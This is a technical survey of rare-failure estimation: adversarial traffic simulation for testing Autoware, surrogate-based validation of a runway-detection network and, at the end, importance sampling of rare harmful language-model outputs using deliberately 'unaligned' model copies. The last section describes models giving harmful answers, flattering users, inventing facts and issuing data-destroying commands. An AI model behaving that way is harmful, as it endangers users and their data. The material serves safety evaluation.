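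Cars driven by these formulas don't crash, so the researchers added human error. They started from a federal survey of crash causes, in which recognition errors such as inattention account for 41% of crashes, bad decisions for 33%, poor control of the car for 11% and sleep for 7%. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. In the 2025 version, drivers can also miss traffic lights and signs. A driver who overlooks something may cut in too closely, run a red light or enter a roundabout without yielding. The simulation therefore uses inattention to represent the other causes too, although a driver who misjudges a gap may behave differently from one who never looked.

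The researchers then adjust the error probabilities until the simulated crashes match official records. Let Aₖᵢ be the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and let Iᵢ be the factor by which they multiply the probability of that error. The simulated rate of type k is then

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ.

An optimiser picks factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the total gap between simulated and recorded rates, Σₖ |R̂ₖ − Rₖ|. For example, if one kind of error caused all the side-on crashes, and the simulation produced two per million miles but the record showed three, the factor would be 1.5. The formula assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so the researchers rerun the simulation after each adjustment and then adjust the factors again.

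### One adversarial vehicle at a time

The proposal distribution is the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, in which most vehicles behave normally and one may turn dangerous. To choose that vehicle, the program looks at every manoeuvre u that each nearby vehicle could make in the current situation s and calculates its *criticality*:

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u).

The first factor in a manoeuvre's criticality is its exposure frequency, meaning how often drivers make it in ordinary traffic. The second is the likelihood that it leads to a crash with the tested car. A manoeuvre needs both factors to get a high score, so harmless lane-keeping scores zero, and a wild swerve scores very little because drivers almost never make one. A vehicle's total, C(s), is the sum of the criticality of all its manoeuvres. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary for that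 step. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive normally.

The method comes from Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They draw the adversary's manoeuvre from

q(u | s) = ε P(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u | s)/C(s),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With probability ε the vehicle behaves as in ordinary traffic, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre in proportion to criticality. As in the earlier pendulum test, the weight of a run is the product of its per-step ratios, here P(u | s)/q(u | s). Vehicles that behave normally contribute a ratio of 1, so only the adversary's choices affect the weight.

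For example, a car in the next lane may cut in close ahead of the tested car and may then brake hard. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Step | Manoeuvre | Exposure frequency | Crash likelihood | Criticality | Proposal probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in its lane | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.4995 | 2 |
| 1 | Cuts in close | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.5005 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | Keeps its speed | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 2 |
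| 2 | Brakes hard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

In ordinary traffic, this leads to a crash with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or once in 20,000 encounters. Under the proposal, the probability is 0.5005 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.138, about one in seven. Each of these crashes has a weight of 0.0020 × 0.18 = 0.00036, so the weighted probability is 0.138 × 0.00036 = 0.00005, the same as in ordinary traffic.

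Feng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where it changed only about six manoeuvres per mile. For one simulated car, it needed 87,400 tests, compared with 43.9 million for crude Monte Carlo. For another, it needed 23,200, compared with 141 million. Its estimates agreed with those from crude Monte Carlo.

### A missing term in the formula

The 2025 and 2026 papers describe the same weighted average in words, but their printed formula, q = ε V/C, omits the term for ordinary behaviour. They also set ε to 3,000 and cite the 2021 paper for this value, although Feng and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With the printed formula and value, the probabilities of all the manoeuvres would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. Restoring the missing term would not make the formula valid, because the weight on ordinary behaviour, 1 − ε, would be −2,999.

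Leaving out ordinary behaviour would bias the estimate. Suppose the tested car also crashes one time in ten when the other car cuts in and keeps its speed, which the program did not predict. The true crash probability is then 0.001 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.00014. With a proposal based on criticality alone, the other car would always brake after cutting in, and the estimate would stay at 0.00005 however many runs the tester added. With the ordinary term, the simulation includes the unpredicted crashes, each with a weight of 0.0040, and the estimate converges on the true value.

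In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues say they multiply the base probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a cap of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. The software probably leaves the rest of the probability with ordinary driving, in which case no manoeuvre drops out and the estimate is unbiased. The researchers chose the caps to get a balanced mix of crash types, but the caps also limit the weights. Each time the adversary behaves normally at a critical moment, the weight grows by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, compared with 2 in the example above. After 20 such moments it can reach about 8, compared with a million, so heavy-tailed weights are much less of a threat on a full lap.

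### The curse of rarity

Instead of using a fixed formula, a neural network could learn how often to make a vehicle drive dangerously, but nearly all driving data contain no danger to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the *curse of rarity* and argue that it affects every part of a self-driving car that relies on deep learning. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous situations.

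Liu and Feng analyze the gradient, the average over the training data that determines how to change the network's weights. Suppose a share b of the data is safety-critical and the rest contributes zero to the gradient on average. Each uneventful example still contributes a random amount, and these amounts cancel only over a very large sample. Let m be the mean square of the individual contributions and μ their mean. If critical and uneventful examples have the same mean square, the variance per example is m − μ² with all the data and bm − μ² when training ignores the uneventful examples. The first is at least 1/b times the second. If one example in a million is critical, using all the data makes the variance at least a million times larger. They note that real data meet these conditions only approximately, and most closely at the start of training.

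*Dense reinforcement learning* applies this idea to testing. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues cut the uncritical moments out of each training run and joined the critical ones together, so that the final reward passes directly back to the decisions that led to it. In one experiment, they trained other vehicles solely to cause a simulated car to crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

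Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward, because a proposal that causes many crashes can still give a poor estimate. Training runs come from a fixed proposal q₀, and the network learns a new proposal q. A run that ends in a crash earns

−(b(x)/q(x)) × (b(x)/q₀(x)),

where b(x) is now the base density of the whole run, and a safe run earns zero. Averaging over runs from q₀ cancels the q₀ in the denominator and leaves minus the integral of b(x)²/q(x) over all crashes. That integral is the mean square of the crash weights under q, which determines the variance of the estimate. Maximising the reward therefore minimises the variance. When the researchers instead drew the training runs from the proposal they were still training, the share of crashes rose but the estimated crash rate came out too low, as it does with under-coverage.

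On a two-lane highway, the learned proposal needed an average of 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million that crude sampling needed. Across all their 2023 experiments, the researchers reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The simulated cars in those experiments crashed very rarely, which left much more room for improvement over crude sampling than Autoware does.

### What the laps found

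Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps over 936 hours on rented servers. The crashes included head-on, side-on, rear-end and sideswipe collisions. The team sorted crashes by the speed difference at impact, from below 5 to above 15 miles an hour.

The laps revealed three faults in the software. One occurred in a small roundabout, where another car sometimes edged into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new route around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed set of test scenarios could easily have missed it. The Autoware developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

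The second fault caused several crashes. When Autoware has the right of way, it does not react to an aggressive driver who is about to merge until the other car is in its path. The third fault appeared during a left turn on a green light, when Autoware stopped in the middle of the intersection to yield to a car approaching from the side. That car had a red light, but Autoware's prediction software doesn't take traffic lights into account. The Autoware manual already listed this as a limitation.

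The crash rate may not reflect all of these faults. In the 2025 version, the researchers excluded laps on which Autoware got stuck. A car that stops in a roundabout is a hazard on a real road, but a lap that ended that way would have been left out of the crash rate.

Autoware also did poorly in fixed scenarios. In the researchers' *Behavioral Competency Test*, it avoided every collision in only six of 14 kinds of situation. It failed in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk and in 71% of those where an oncoming car drifted into its lane. The researchers chose the cases to cover different levels of risk, so these percentages are not crash rates. But they make it more plausible that Autoware's planning software is much worse than a human driver.

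Liu and colleagues also tested two real cars at the Mcity track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its tests, five with a dummy car turning across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. A Lincoln running Autoware drove laps among virtual vehicles and had several virtual crashes, including one with a car that ran a red light. The researchers wanted to show that the procedures work on a track, not to produce comprehensive results. Ten chosen cases don't usefully limit how high the Tesla's crash rate could be, and because the two cars took different tests, the results don't show which is safer.

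### Two reports with different crash rates

The same group had published another crash rate for Autoware in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, March 2025), the report that introduced their traffic simulator.

| | TeraSim report | Driving Intelligence Test |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
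| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Ratio | about 2,200 | about 1,000 |

More than half of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark. The 3.00 benchmark comes from Michigan crash records for 2016–2021, while the 1.86 benchmark is close to the American average of about 1.9 that Feng and colleagues used in 2023. The TeraSim result would be about 1,400 times the Michigan human rate.

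The papers do not explain why Autoware's own rate fell by 28%. The identical computing time suggests that both figures come from the same set of runs, and excluding laps on which Autoware got stuck might account for the smaller number of episodes, but none of the papers confirms either explanation. Sun and colleagues also say that dense reinforcement learning set the frequency of dangerous behaviour, while the later papers describe the fixed factor of 3,000. This difference between the proposals should not matter, because unbiased proposals converge on the same crash rate for the same traffic.

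Chance alone could explain the gap. If a lap is about a mile long, 3,500 laps of ordinary traffic would contain about ten Autoware crashes, and an estimate based on ten crashes has a relative error of about 30%. The error under the adversarial proposal could be smaller or larger, depending on the weights.

The crash rate reported in October 2026 describes Autoware as it was in 2025 or earlier, because the 2025 version already reported the same rate from the same number of laps. The competency results did change. Autoware now passes the cut-in test, which it failed in 2025, and fails the unprotected left turn, which it passed then. Some of the test cases changed too, so this doesn't prove that the software behaves differently.

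### Why a matching human crash rate proves little

Liu and colleagues report that simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records, and that the mix of crash types and locations also matches closely. They present this agreement as evidence that the traffic is realistic, but they tuned the error probabilities to produce it, and according to the 2025 version they used the same Michigan data for the tuning. The match therefore shows that the tuning worked, and it would be evidence of realism only if the records had not been used in the tuning.

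Many traffic models can produce the same human crash rate, because that rate depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how often drivers escape them. The two invented models below would both pass the researchers' check.

| | Traffic A | Traffic B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins per million miles | 30 | 300 |
| Share that human drivers avoid | 90% | 99% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
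| Crashes per million miles for a car that avoids half | 15 | 150 |

The tested car looks ten times worse in traffic B, although human drivers are equally safe in both. For a car much worse than a human driver, the estimated crash rate depends mainly on how many near misses the traffic contains, and crash records don't include near misses. Researchers could compare near misses in the simulation with those in recorded traffic, or check the model's predictions for a city whose crash records they had not used. Liu and colleagues show a wide range of values for traffic density, speed and waiting times at lights, but say they have no real data to compare them with.

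The human crash record is also incomplete. Drivers don't report every minor crash, while the simulator registers every contact, even below 5 miles an hour. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes alone is 3.77 per million miles, higher than the 3.00 used here for all crashes, although Waymo's figure covers denser cities and counts each vehicle separately. If the true human rate were twice as high, the researchers would have to make simulated drivers' errors about twice as common, and Autoware would crash more often too. The ratio of Autoware's crash rate to the human rate would change less than either rate, as long as other drivers' errors cause most of Autoware's crashes.

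The researchers could reweight their stored laps for other error rates and publish a range of results. In the two-step example, doubling the frequency of close cut-ins doubles the crash probability, and doubling the frequency of hard braking as well quadruples it. Even if the model produces ten times too many near misses, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers in this traffic, so the conclusion that it is far less safe than they are is more reliable than the figure of 3.01 × 10⁻³.

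### Perfect perception and a human stand-in

The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects. In the TeraSim test, the planner also received the true state of the traffic lights. Both crash rates therefore describe Autoware with perfect perception. The complete system would probably crash more often, since it could also overlook a pedestrian or misjudge a distance. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated camera and lidar data in future tests, which will be necessary for systems that use a single neural network to go from images to steering.

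The program chooses the adversary using crash likelihoods that assume a human is driving the tested car, because the car's own driving system is a black box. This surrogate model is a poor match for a system that crashes 1,000 times as often as people do. In one of the 2025 scenario tests, the car had to brake at more than 4.3 metres per second squared to avoid a left-turning vehicle, but Autoware never braked harder than 3. The TeraSim report describes a crash in which Autoware stopped for a car that cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. The program may assign a low crash likelihood to situations like these, because a human driver would have handled them.

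A poor surrogate can make the estimate much less precise, although it does not bias it as long as ordinary behaviour keeps some probability. The program makes a predicted collision up to 3,000 times more likely and reduces its weight by the same factor. A collision that the surrogate did not predict stays as rare as in ordinary traffic and keeps a weight of around 1, so a few laps with such collisions can dominate the result.

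Much of the reported crash rate seems to come from crashes with weights above 1/3,000, which occur where the caps limited the amplification or where the surrogate predicted no danger. If every lap were a mile long and ended in a crash with a weight of 1/3,000, the estimate would be 0.00033 crashes per mile, about a ninth of the reported rate. The effective sample size over the crashed laps would measure how many of them the estimate depends on.

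Counting crashes in ordinary simulated traffic would also check the result, without a surrogate or weights. At one crash every 332 miles, about 33,000 miles would contain 100 crashes and give the rate to within 10%. If a lap is about a mile, that is nine or ten times as many laps as the researchers ran. The same check would take 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

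## Testing a runway-detection network with few simulations

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Two of the four researchers worked at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. They run the network about a thousand times, fit a surrogate model to the results, and calculate the failure probability from the surrogate. This relies on a surrogate much more heavily than the Autoware study did, which used one to predict which vehicles might cause a crash but found the crashes by running Autoware.

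The certification target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how Xwing might argue for certification. It classes a missed runway as less severe than a catastrophic failure, with an illustrative limit of one in 10,000 approaches.

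Engineers often evaluate a neural network only on images held back from training. Xwing had 3,488 such images from nine flights. Even if the network found the runway in all of them, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the failure probability of only about one in 1,200, and images from the same flight are not independent. A flight simulator can supply more images, but simulations take time. Each simulation also gives only a pass or fail, whereas the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting require a measure of how close each safe run came to failing.

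### Choosing the next test

Like Bayesian optimisation, *Bayesian safety validation* uses a Gaussian process to predict the outcomes of untested inputs. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal, and values at nearby points are usually more strongly correlated. Conditioning it on the test results gives a prediction for every other input, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the tested inputs.

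The method codes passes as negative numbers and failures as positive ones, fits the Gaussian process, and converts its prediction at x into a failure probability f(x) between 0 and 1. The predicted failure boundary is where f(x) = 0.5. With σ(x) for the standard deviation and b(x) for the base density, each round selects three tests:

- *Exploration* picks the input with the highest σ(x) b(x)^(1/(αt)), where t is the number of the round and α is a constant.
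- *Boundary refinement* picks the input with the highest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] b(x)^(1/(αt)). The product f(1 − f) is largest on the predicted boundary.
- *Failure sampling* draws an input at random from the base distribution, restricted to places where f(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5.

The exponent 1/(αt) shrinks over time, so the search starts with likely conditions and later spreads to unlikely ones.

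For a simplified example, suppose that only the distance to the runway varies, from 0 to 4 nautical miles, and that all distances are equally likely. The density then has no effect on the first two rules. The network has found the runway at 0.5 miles (coded −1) and missed it at 2.5 miles (coded +1). Let the correlation between two distances be e^(−gap), where the gap is in miles. The prediction and its variance are

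z(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y and σ(x)² = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where y holds the two results, k the correlations of x with the two tests, and K the correlations between the tests. We convert z to a failure probability with f = 1/(1 + e^(−5z)).

| Distance (miles) | Predicted failure probability | Exploration score | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | **0.34** |
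| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | **0.97** | 0.28 |

Exploration tests the network at 4 miles, the point farthest from any result. Boundary refinement tests it at 1.5 miles, halfway between the pass and the failure. Failure sampling draws a random distance between about 1.4 and 4 miles. If the network misses the runway at 1.5 miles, the new boundary will be at 1 mile.

After the last round, the most likely failure is the input with the highest base density among those where the real network failed. For the failure probability, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two inputs and compute

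p ≈ Σ b(xᵢ) Î(xᵢ) / Σ b(xᵢ),

where Î(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at xᵢ and 0 otherwise. This step doesn't run the network at all.

### Toy problems

Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three problems with two inputs and known failure probabilities. They compared it with four ways of choosing all the tests in advance, using the same Gaussian process and 999 runs each. The table shows the relative error of the estimated failure probability.

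| Failure regions | Uniform random | Latin hypercube | Sobol sequence | Regular grid | Bayesian safety validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 45% | 51% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | 17% | 24% | 27% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three | 5% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences are standard ways of spreading points evenly. The researchers also tried crude Monte Carlo and an adaptive form of importance sampling, with up to 252,500 runs each. Both needed far more runs than Bayesian safety validation, and crude Monte Carlo produced no estimate on the first problem.

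They then tested the three rules separately on the two squares, with 90 runs. Boundary refinement alone gave an estimate that was 94% off, because without exploration it can keep refining a single failure region. The estimate was 4.4% off with exploration alone and 3.6% off with all three rules, too small a difference over five repetitions to show that the other two rules improve it. Those two rules did help find failures, raising the share of failing tests from 4% to 30%.

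### The runway experiment

The tests of the runway network varied two inputs, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distance was up to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered each image, and a test counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 tests.

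A stable estimate can still be wrong, and the researchers had no true value or baseline to compare theirs with. Crude sampling is a realistic way to check the estimate at this failure rate. The researchers note that 999 crude runs would have produced only about six failures, but six failures would give the failure probability to within about 41%, enough to reveal an error of a factor of three. About 17,000 crude runs would give it to within 10%.

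The estimate is also hard to compare with a failure limit set per approach, because each test is a single image. An aircraft passes through every distance during an approach, so a network that always failed at 3.5 miles would miss the runway on every approach. Whether that matters depends on the rest of the landing system, which tracks the runway between images and checks the network's output.

Durand and colleagues stopped the same method after 33 rounds and reported the same failure probability, 5.8 × 10⁻³. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because they used different base distributions, with about 18% of distances beyond 2 miles compared with 5% in the main study. As an example of what an applicant could do next, they suggest using the network only below 2 miles, where it would meet the limit of one in 10,000. That conclusion holds only if the failures the surrogate missed in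 that range have a total probability of at most 0.01%, which is hard to establish with about 100 tests.

Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the base distribution and suggest learning it from flight data. They also propose flying some of the safer test points to check whether the network responds to real runways as it does to simulated ones.

### Errors in the surrogate

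The main objection to this method is that any mistake the surrogate makes about where the system fails goes directly into the answer. Apart from the small error of the grid,

estimate − p = P(false alarms) − P(missed failures),

where both probabilities are under the base distribution. If the surrogate misses failures with a total probability of 0.1%, the estimate is too low by 0.001. That is 15% of a true value of 0.0068, but it would hide a failure probability of 0.001 completely. Moss and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, but this can apply only to the surrogate's failure probability, not the network's.

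On the toy problems, high overall accuracy did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the failure probability. On the first one, the surrogate trained on a regular grid classified 99.3% of the input space correctly, but its estimate was off by 58%.

The estimate for the runway network also has no error bar. Under a Gaussian process, the failure probability is a random quantity, as *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) explains. A tester could therefore draw many functions from the fitted process and calculate a failure probability from each. The spread of these probabilities would indicate how uncertain the estimate is, but only if the correlations assumed in the Gaussian process suit the system.

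More inputs make this harder. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses six parameters to describe a landing approach, and covers only clear daylight with the runway fully visible. A grid with 500 values for each parameter would have 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points. Random sampling could replace the grid, but most inputs would still be far from any test, where the surrogate's prediction returns to 50%. Adding tests helps, but the time to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests.

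A Gaussian process can also give a wrong estimate with high confidence. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* includes a diffusion problem with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 1.39 × 10⁻⁴. A standard Gaussian-process method met its own stopping rule after 220 runs and returned an estimate of zero. A neural-network surrogate, refined near the failure boundary, gave an estimate within 3% of the true value. The paper also reports 220 runs for this method, but that figure spreads 512 initial runs over 50 repetitions, and a single application would take about 720. Choosing the refinement runs at random instead gave estimates 22% to 63% too low on the paper's three problems with 100 inputs.

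Another remedy is to run the real system wherever the surrogate's prediction is close to the boundary, and trust the surrogate elsewhere. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Li and Xiu (2010) and replaces many of those extra runs with local surrogates. Neither version helps with a failure region that the surrogate confidently predicts to be safe.

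### Using the surrogate only as a guide

With importance sampling, the tester can use the surrogate to construct the proposal distribution and run the real system to determine which samples fail. As in the Autoware study, an inaccurate surrogate then makes the failure-probability estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that the tester fixes the proposal in advance and it can sample every possible failure.

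Suppose Xwing's surrogate correctly predicts failures with a total probability of 0.0058 but misses others with a total probability of 0.001, so the true failure probability is 0.0068. The engineers run the network on 1,000 new images, half from the base distribution and half from the predicted failure region. Each failure in the predicted region has a weight of about 0.0115, and each missed failure has a weight of 2. The resulting estimate is correct on average, with a relative error of 21%, compared with 38% if all 1,000 images came from the base distribution. If the surrogate had missed nothing, the relative error would be 3%.

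These 1,000 runs would include at least one missed failure only about 39% of the time. Otherwise, the estimate would again be close to 0.0058, and its apparent error would be small. With 10,000 runs, the chance of including at least one rises above 99%. Removing the bias therefore requires many extra runs, most of them to look for failures where the surrogate predicts none.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, try to avoid this cost by using the same runs to train the surrogate and to estimate the probability. Their method, KDE-AIS, repeats four steps:

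1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and calculate π(x), the probability that input x fails.
2. Build a smooth proposal roughly proportional to b(x)π(x)^0.97. The exponent below 1 guards against trusting the surrogate too much.
3. Mix in a share of the base distribution, which shrinks slowly enough that the search never stops exploring.
4. Draw a few inputs, usually five, and run the real system on them.

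The simplest estimate is the standard importance-sampling one, with weights based on the average density of all the proposals, as in the earlier pendulum test. Renganathan and Booth prove that this estimate is unbiased, but their proof treats the proposals as fixed. In practice, later proposals concentrate around each failure, which raises the average proposal density there and lowers that failure's weight. This may be why the estimates were consistently too low on one of their test functions, though they attribute the error to surrogate inaccuracies that distorted the proposals.

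They prefer a second estimate, which starts from the surrogate's failure probability and adds a correction from the real runs:

estimate = surrogate's failure probability + (1/N) Σ [I(xᵢ) − Î(xᵢ)] w(xᵢ).

Each missed failure raises the estimate by its weight divided by N, and each false alarm lowers it. However, the correction uses the same real runs that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process fitted without noise, as in the paper's formulas, passes through its training results, so I and Î agree on every training run and the correction is zero. As described, the preferred estimate is therefore little more than the surrogate's estimate, with the same weakness as in Bayesian safety validation. Correcting the surrogate requires runs it was not trained on. A tester could set some aside, or train two surrogates on separate halves of the data and correct each with the other half.

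Renganathan and Booth's preferred estimate was accurate in their experiments. For a steel shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, it came close to the true value with fewer than 100 runs. But the four test systems were explicit formulas with two to five inputs, which a Gaussian process can learn well from few runs. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that both the Gaussian process and their way of building the proposal scale poorly to more inputs.

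KDE-AIS also needs a graded output, such as how far a beam bends, so it could not use the runway network's pass-or-fail results directly. But the network gives each detection a confidence score, and Xwing discards detections that score below 0.7. That score could serve as the graded output if it falls steadily as the network gets closer to missing the runway.

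## Rare outputs of a language model on a fixed prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The disturbance is the series of random draws, and the base distribution is the model's distribution over outputs. A failure is any output with a specified property, such as dangerous instructions or a command that deletes a database. This section covers the failure probability for a single prompt, not how it varies between prompts.

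The model computes the probability of each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the exact probability of that output. Testers therefore don't have to estimate the base distribution over outputs from recordings or expert judgement, as they do for sensor noise and traffic.

Suppose users send one prompt a million times a day, and one answer in a million is harmful. The model gives one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on any day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%, and over a week it is 99.9%. A developer who samples 10,000 answers before release has a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one.

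### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much harmful behaviour a single answer can miss. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent them without any tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. For each request they collected one "greedy" answer, which always uses the most likely next token, and 10,000 randomly sampled ones. A second language model judged which answers were harmful.

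| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase comes from harmful answers that are fairly common. A model that answers a request harmfully 40% of the time may still have a harmless greedy answer, and a few random samples would reveal the harmful ones. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the number of samples grew, so harmful answers must be rare for many requests. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed.

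### The weight of an output

Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces the failure more often than the model being tested, and the natural choice is another language model. Both models assign a probability to every token, so the importance weight of an output is the product, over its tokens, of the tested model's probability divided by the proposal's.

Suppose a model controls a computer, and a failure is any command that destroys the user's data. One such command is "delete all files", which has three tokens. The proposal distribution is an altered copy of the model.

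| Token | Probability, original model | Probability, altered copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| all | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whole command | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |

The copy writes this command 400 times as often as the original, so each occurrence counts as 1/400 of a failure. The command appears about 200 times in 10,000 outputs from the copy, and (200 × 1/400)/10,000 gives the original's probability of 0.00005.

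Suppose "erase the disk" is the only other destructive command, also with a probability of 0.00005, and the copy produces it half as often as the original, so its weight is 2. It appears 0.25 times on average in 10,000 outputs from the copy, so 78% of such experiments contain none and return an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true failure probability. If the copy had made both commands 400 times as common, every failure would have a weight of 0.0025 and the relative error would be about 5%. A good proposal must therefore make all the ways of failing more common by similar factors. This gets harder as outputs get longer, because small differences in the ratios multiply and make the weights heavy-tailed.

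Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original. With 500 to 1,000 outputs per request, their weighted estimates generally agreed with crude estimates from 10,000 outputs, which is 10 to 20 times as many. They also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. The reduction in outputs needed was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

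For the rarest answers, this agreement is weak evidence. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a reference probability of 10⁻⁴, but the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000, which makes the remaining references too high on average when the true probabilities are very low. Some of the weighted estimates go down to 5 × 10⁻¹², far below what crude sampling could check. An estimate that low means the original model would practically never write the harmful answers in the sample. It could still have a one-in-a-million probability of writing a different harmful answer that the copy did not happen to produce.

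### Iterative Unalignment

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which Hanming Yang and colleagues at Columbia University published in September 2026, deals with events as rare as one in a billion. Angell's team needs some harmful outputs to tune its altered copy, and at one in a billion a tester has none. Yang's team instead trains the copy with a signal that is informative even when the event never happens. Training starts from an exact copy of the model and repeats five steps:

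1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Score each output with a smooth stand-in signal, S, that points towards the event.
3. Subtract a penalty, λR, for how far the copy has moved from the original model.
4. Change the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average of S − λR.
5. Adjust λ according to the effective sample size.

After 300 rounds, the tester freezes the copy, draws new outputs from it and computes the usual weighted estimate. This estimate counts only outputs where the event happened and does not use the stand-in signal.

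If the event is a certain token appearing anywhere in the output, S is that token's average log-probability over all positions. A token with a probability of one in a billion at each position will almost certainly not appear in a batch of 128, but the model still computes its probability, and the training can raise it.

The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token u at each position:

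R = Σ over positions Σ over u of q(u) ln[q(u)/p(u)],

where p is the original model and q the copy. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier cases, measured token by token. In the example, raising "delete" from 0.001 to 0.2 and shrinking all other first tokens in proportion costs 0.2 ln 200 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.999) = 0.88.

Penalising the variance of the weights directly would work badly, because the measured variance is misleadingly small when a batch contains none of the failures that the copy writes too rarely, such as "erase the disk". The divergence R depends mainly on outputs the copy writes often, so it can be estimated well from a batch. It also discourages the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to produce the event.

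With too small a λ, the copy collapses onto a few outputs, and with too large a λ, it hardly changes. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust λ after each batch:

new λ = λ × exp[0.01 × (target − effective sample size ratio)].

The ratio is the effective sample size divided by the number of outputs. Until the event appears in 10% of the batch, the calculation uses the whole batch and the target ratio is 0.005. After that, it uses only the outputs with the event, and the target ratio is 0.1.

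These settings limit how much the feedback can raise λ. The effective sample size of 128 outputs is at least 1, so the ratio is at least 1/128, or 0.0078, which is always above the first target. λ can therefore only fall in the first phase, and it can rise by at most 0.1% per round in the second. In practice, the penalty starts high (λ = 10) and then mostly falls, more slowly when the weights are uneven.

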